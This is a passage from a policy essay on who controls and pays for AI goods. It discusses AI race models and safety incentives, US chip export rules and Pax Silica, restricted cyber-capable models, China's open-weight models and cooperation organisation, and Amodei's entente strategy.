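| Preventing an accident that would cross borders | No | No | Public |
| Safety research | Not after publication | No | Public once published |
| Open model weights | Not after release | No | Public once released |
| Frontier models on the developer's servers | Yes | Only when the servers are busy | Club |
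| AI cyber defence | From the tool, but not from every repair it leads to | Very little | Mixed |
| Chips and computing capacity | Yes | Yes | Private |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, so a leader can make a free model much less useful by restricting access to chips. Publishing weights also shares a model's dangers, since users can remove its safeguards. A leader may keep its strongest models closed because of these dangers or because it wants to charge for them, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which.

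Cyber defence is a mixed case. When an AI system finds a flaw in widely used software, the software's maker can repair it for every user in the world. Until then, only those with access to the AI system know that they are exposed.

### Who pays to prevent an accident?

Suppose that safety research costing 10 would cut the chance of a disaster by 2 percentage points, and that the disaster would cost the world 1,000. The research is worth 20 to the world, so a country that would bear more than half of the damage gains even if it pays for all of the research.

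A leading power's own precautions may not be enough to protect it from an AI disaster. If an American and a Chinese project each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is 9.75 per cent. The United States could eliminate the risk from its own project and still face a 5 per cent risk from the Chinese one. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called goods of this kind "weakest-link" goods, because everyone's protection depends on the least careful contributor, as on an island where each resident maintains one stretch of the sea wall.

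A leader therefore has a selfish reason to give safety methods away, even to its rivals. But some of these methods also make AI more useful, so sharing them may reduce the leader's advantage. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it helped make chatbots a commercial success.

### Spending a lead on safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − E if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster, where E measures the enmity between the teams.

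Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by L. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level more than L below the leader's, so it can expect slightly less than S − L. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − E)S. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as:

S ≤ L/E

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, up to 1. In the table, a lead of 0.25 is a quarter of the speed a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

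| Leader's advantage, L | Chance of a safe outcome if E = 0.5 | Chance of a safe outcome if E = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that a larger lead and less hostility make the outcome safer, while additional teams and more knowledge of one another's capabilities can increase the danger. With two completely hostile teams whose capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average risk is 50 per cent if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and about 67 per cent if both teams know both.

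Later models qualify these results. *To Regulate or Not* (The Anh Han and colleagues, 2020) found that the effect of competition depends on how long the race lasts. If the race can be won soon, teams that ignore precautions tend to win, at society's expense. In a long race, society may sometimes benefit from more risk-taking. Robert Trager and colleagues (2022) found that when research makes safety easier to achieve, competitors may build more powerful systems, as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. This can cancel some of the safety gain.

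A real leader might also use its advantage to get further ahead, but the leader in *Racing to the Precipice* can use it only for safety. The model ends when the first team finishes, so it leaves out a careless follower that builds its own system a year later.

### What the proposals to slow down assume

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing frontier AI development. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

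A company can admit evaluators without falling far behind. Coordinating the pace among American companies is a bigger sacrifice, because it uses up part of the country's lead over China unless China slows down too. If the lead is about seven months, a three-month American pause would leave about four. Global cooperation does not depend on a lead, but governments would need ways to check that others were keeping their promises.

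In the race model, a company's room for caution depends on its lead over its nearest competitor. If an American company is well ahead of every Chinese one but only weeks ahead of another American company, the national lead gives it little room for caution. Anthropic's policy reflects this problem. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company no longer promises to pause for lack of safeguards when it has no significant lead over a competitor.

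An enforceable safety agreement would work better than relying on a lead. If both teams in the model accepted full safety, the leader would still win, and its expected gain would rise from L/E to 1. The follower would also gain unless it was completely hostile to the leader, because it would avoid disaster even though its rival led. Evaluators could help by confirming that each side was taking precautions, but judging by the model, they could make the race more dangerous if they also revealed how close it was.

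### Who may buy American chips?

The American government has tried several ways to set terms for access to its AI technology. Its recent documents call AI "Super Intelligence" because President Trump ordered the name change, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*.

| Policy | Who gets access | What Washington asks in return |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | 18 partners without limit, most others up to a cap | Matching export controls and security policies for a higher cap |
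| Bilateral chip deals, from May 2025 | Selected governments, including Gulf states | Protection against resale to China, and in some cases investment |
| AI exports programme, 2026 | Buyers it considers trustworthy | Payment for a mostly American package |
| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | More than 20 supporters | Joint protection of supply chains |
| Chip sales to China, from August 2025 | Approved customers | 15 per cent of revenue, later 25 per cent |

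The diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, set terms for importing the advanced GPUs that train and run AI models. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), most countries outside a group of 18 key allies and partners could each import up to 50,000 of these chips. A government could double its cap by aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy. Small orders did not count toward the cap, and approved national companies could buy up to 320,000 GPUs over two years. Trusted allied companies could run many chips abroad, but the White House wanted the rule to keep "frontier training at home". The United States would have shared the use of AI much more freely than the means of building the best models.

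The capped countries included India, Switzerland and Mexico, as Crouse (2025) reports in *Trump Rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports Crackdown Remains*. The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security complained in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have burdened American companies and reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

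Separate bargains took its place. That month the United Arab Emirates promised to do more to prevent chips from being diverted, and to invest in American data centres at least as powerful as those it would build at home with American technology. An agreement reached in November 2026 will allow Qatar to import tens of billions of dollars of advanced chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). At an assumed 40,000 dollars each, even 20 billion dollars would buy 500,000 chips, ten times the ordinary cap under the diffusion rule.

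Some countries can do better by bargaining than they would have under the caps. But a government that negotiates alone may not know what others gave in return, and Washington can ask for more from those with the most to lose. A general rule limits this discrimination even when its terms are strict.

Washington brought back some general restrictions in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre, in any country, that gives Chinese companies a significant amount of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers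 likely smuggling routes. Exports of these chips to about 40 countries already required licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the shipment. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. American owners may be easier to supervise, but the exemption also helps American companies win business.

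The Commerce Department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. This is a joint threat of the kind Clayton and colleagues describe, since a country that is lax about chips could lose sales of unrelated goods. The burden could fall on governments that gain little from keeping American chips away from China.

### Packages for export

The AI exports programme both offers and restricts technology. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) invited groups of companies to assemble complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States, and Americans should own at least 51 per cent of the company that owns the model. Groups may use an open model that a qualifying American-owned company adapts and supports, unless a Chinese company developed it.

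Foreign companies may also join. In exceptional cases, one may supply the main hardware or the model, but only in packages for its own country, so a French company could in principle supply the model for France but not for Morocco.

The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) counted 78 applications. In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups, led by 19 companies according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a "menu" from which American diplomats will present the groups' packages to foreign buyers. The chosen groups also get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal loans.

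The programme is closer to export promotion than to providing a public good, because foreign customers pay for what they receive, though American taxpayers may bear some of the lending risk. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government should use the programme for statecraft, not merely to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If such deals make up most of the programme, it adds little to what other countries could already buy.

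Washington has most reason to help buyers who have an alternative. The notice favours packages for markets where American support could decide whether a buyer chooses technology from the United States or from a rival such as China. Such a buyer can ask for better terms, but it has less bargaining power once its hospitals and ministries depend on one supplier's cloud services. It can protect itself by keeping its data in a form that another system can use, or by buying some layers elsewhere. Since 30 November, American companies have been able to apply for support for single deals that include only the layers a buyer wants.

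### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led coalition to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Its members can offer what the United States lacks, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Japanese materials. Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* lists Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan among those that joined at the coalition's 2026 summit.

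On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a further declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories called protecting sensitive technologies and infrastructure a shared task and planned five working groups, on topics such as supply chains and AI security. They also supported cooperation in enforcing their rules against undue foreign access or control.

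The benefits are less definite than the duties. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports 50 million dollars in American aid, a training programme with Stanford University and a "Pax Pass" to help AI-related goods cross borders. The aid would come to 2.5 million dollars per country if split equally among 20 countries. Members may gain much more from reliable supplies and investment, but the declaration does not guarantee any of them a particular number of chips.

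Singapore's case shows that membership does not guarantee protection from new restrictions. The Commerce Department released its new licensing rule one day after Singapore signed the declaration, and Singapore was on the list. Officials had a security reason, since smugglers can use a trusted trading centre as easily as any other. But a country that accepts common duties will expect some protection in return.

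Pax Silica resembles a k-group more than a good provided by a hegemon, since several members control parts of the supply chain that the others cannot quickly replace. The Netherlands and Japan could use that position to ask for dependable access in return for their cooperation, while members that mainly want to buy chips have less to offer.

### Charging China for chips

In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for export licences. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent.

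Because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports, the administration instead imposed a 25 per cent import tariff in January 2026 on chips that enter the United States for testing before going on to China. Chinese customers together may receive at most half the quantity of a given chip that American customers receive.

The charge would bring the Treasury $250 million on $1 billion of chip sales. It is a rent, because it comes from control over a scarce product and funds no good that China shares. China could still gain from buying the chips if they were worth more to it than their price. Selling them is an odd policy for a government that wants a longer lead, since each sale adds to China's computing power.

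In practice the charge may bring in very little. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026) reports that Nvidia assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its latest forecast. Beijing has discouraged purchases and supported Chinese chipmakers, as a country would if it expected the seller to use its dependence against it later.

### Access to the strongest models

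Companies have set most of the terms for access to models. The November rule removed the diffusion rule's control on exporting advanced model weights. Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners for defensive work after finding that it was unusually good at discovering and exploiting software flaws. The first members of this program, Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and asked its partners to share what they learned.

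OpenAI also restricted its GPT-6 Astra model so that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Some outsiders contribute expertise instead of money. For example, The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra before its release.

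These restrictions are much easier to justify on security grounds than the charge on chips, because releasing the full tools to everyone would help attackers as well as defenders. Foreigners also benefit when Apple or Microsoft fixes software they use. But a bank in Kenya or a power company in Peru that wrote its own software would have to find the flaws without the best tools, while attackers might soon have similar models. A leader could help such organizations by scanning their systems for them, without handing over the model.

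### What China offers

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models. Foreign governments can download and adapt these models, and Beijing cannot take back the copies. American companies also publish open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss in 2025, but they usually keep their best ones closed.

Releasing models openly also serves Chinese interests. It attracts foreign developers who might otherwise build on American systems, and it costs little once a model exists. Companies can stop releasing new versions, and a model may reflect Chinese censorship until someone retrains it. But even a country that never uses a Chinese model may benefit, because American suppliers cannot charge as much when a good free alternative is available.

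China's other offer is an international organisation, which it first proposed in July 2025. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and others founded it in Shanghai a year later. The Arabic news site Arab48 also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African members. The founding agreement promises joint contribution, shared benefit, and AI that is safe and fair.

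These are aims rather than supplies of chips or money, so it is too early to call the organisation a source of public goods. It does give poorer countries a formal place in a body that might write rules, and many of them have no such place in Pax Silica. China, as host and main sponsor, will probably have more influence over those rules than most members.

Kazakhstan has joined both the Chinese organisation and Pax Silica. In Kikuchi and Liu's model, each small country can belong to only one superpower's club, but neither Washington nor Beijing has yet made Kazakhstan choose.

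### Amodei's entente

Amodei proposed a more ambitious bargain in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chains, develop AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support for its effort to promote democracy. Eventually even its adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing and took the same bargain.

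The plan combines inducement with pressure, and the balance between them determines whether it would be benevolent. Suppose a country would gain 10 from AI's benefits and lose 6 from the coalition's political conditions. Joining would leave it 4 better off. But if refusing meant military and economic isolation that left it 5 worse off, it would still join if the conditions made it lose up to 15, and could end up 5 worse off than before the coalition existed.

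Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. The precedent is mixed. Many countries accepted inspections and gained research reactors and training, but India used American heavy water and a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

The physicist Max Tegmark objected in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people, so a coalition that rushed to build it first would endanger itself and everyone else. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, partly answers this by arguing that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies time to build AI more carefully. This is the race model's case for a larger lead, and it has the same weakness, because competing companies inside the coalition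 might use up the time. Amodei proposed common rules to prevent that. He also warned that democratic governments could turn powerful AI against their own people.

His September proposal gave cooperation a larger role. The entente would have brought adversaries in once the democracies were clearly ahead, largely on the democracies' terms. Global cooperation on the pace of development would need China's consent while China could still refuse, so China could ask for something in return.

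The entente also asks countries to give up their alternatives in exchange for benefits that would arrive over many years. A coalition with a decisive lead could later demand more in return. Those countries would be safer if the coalition delivered some of the benefits in a form it could not take back, such as downloaded models and installed chips, although both would eventually become obsolete.
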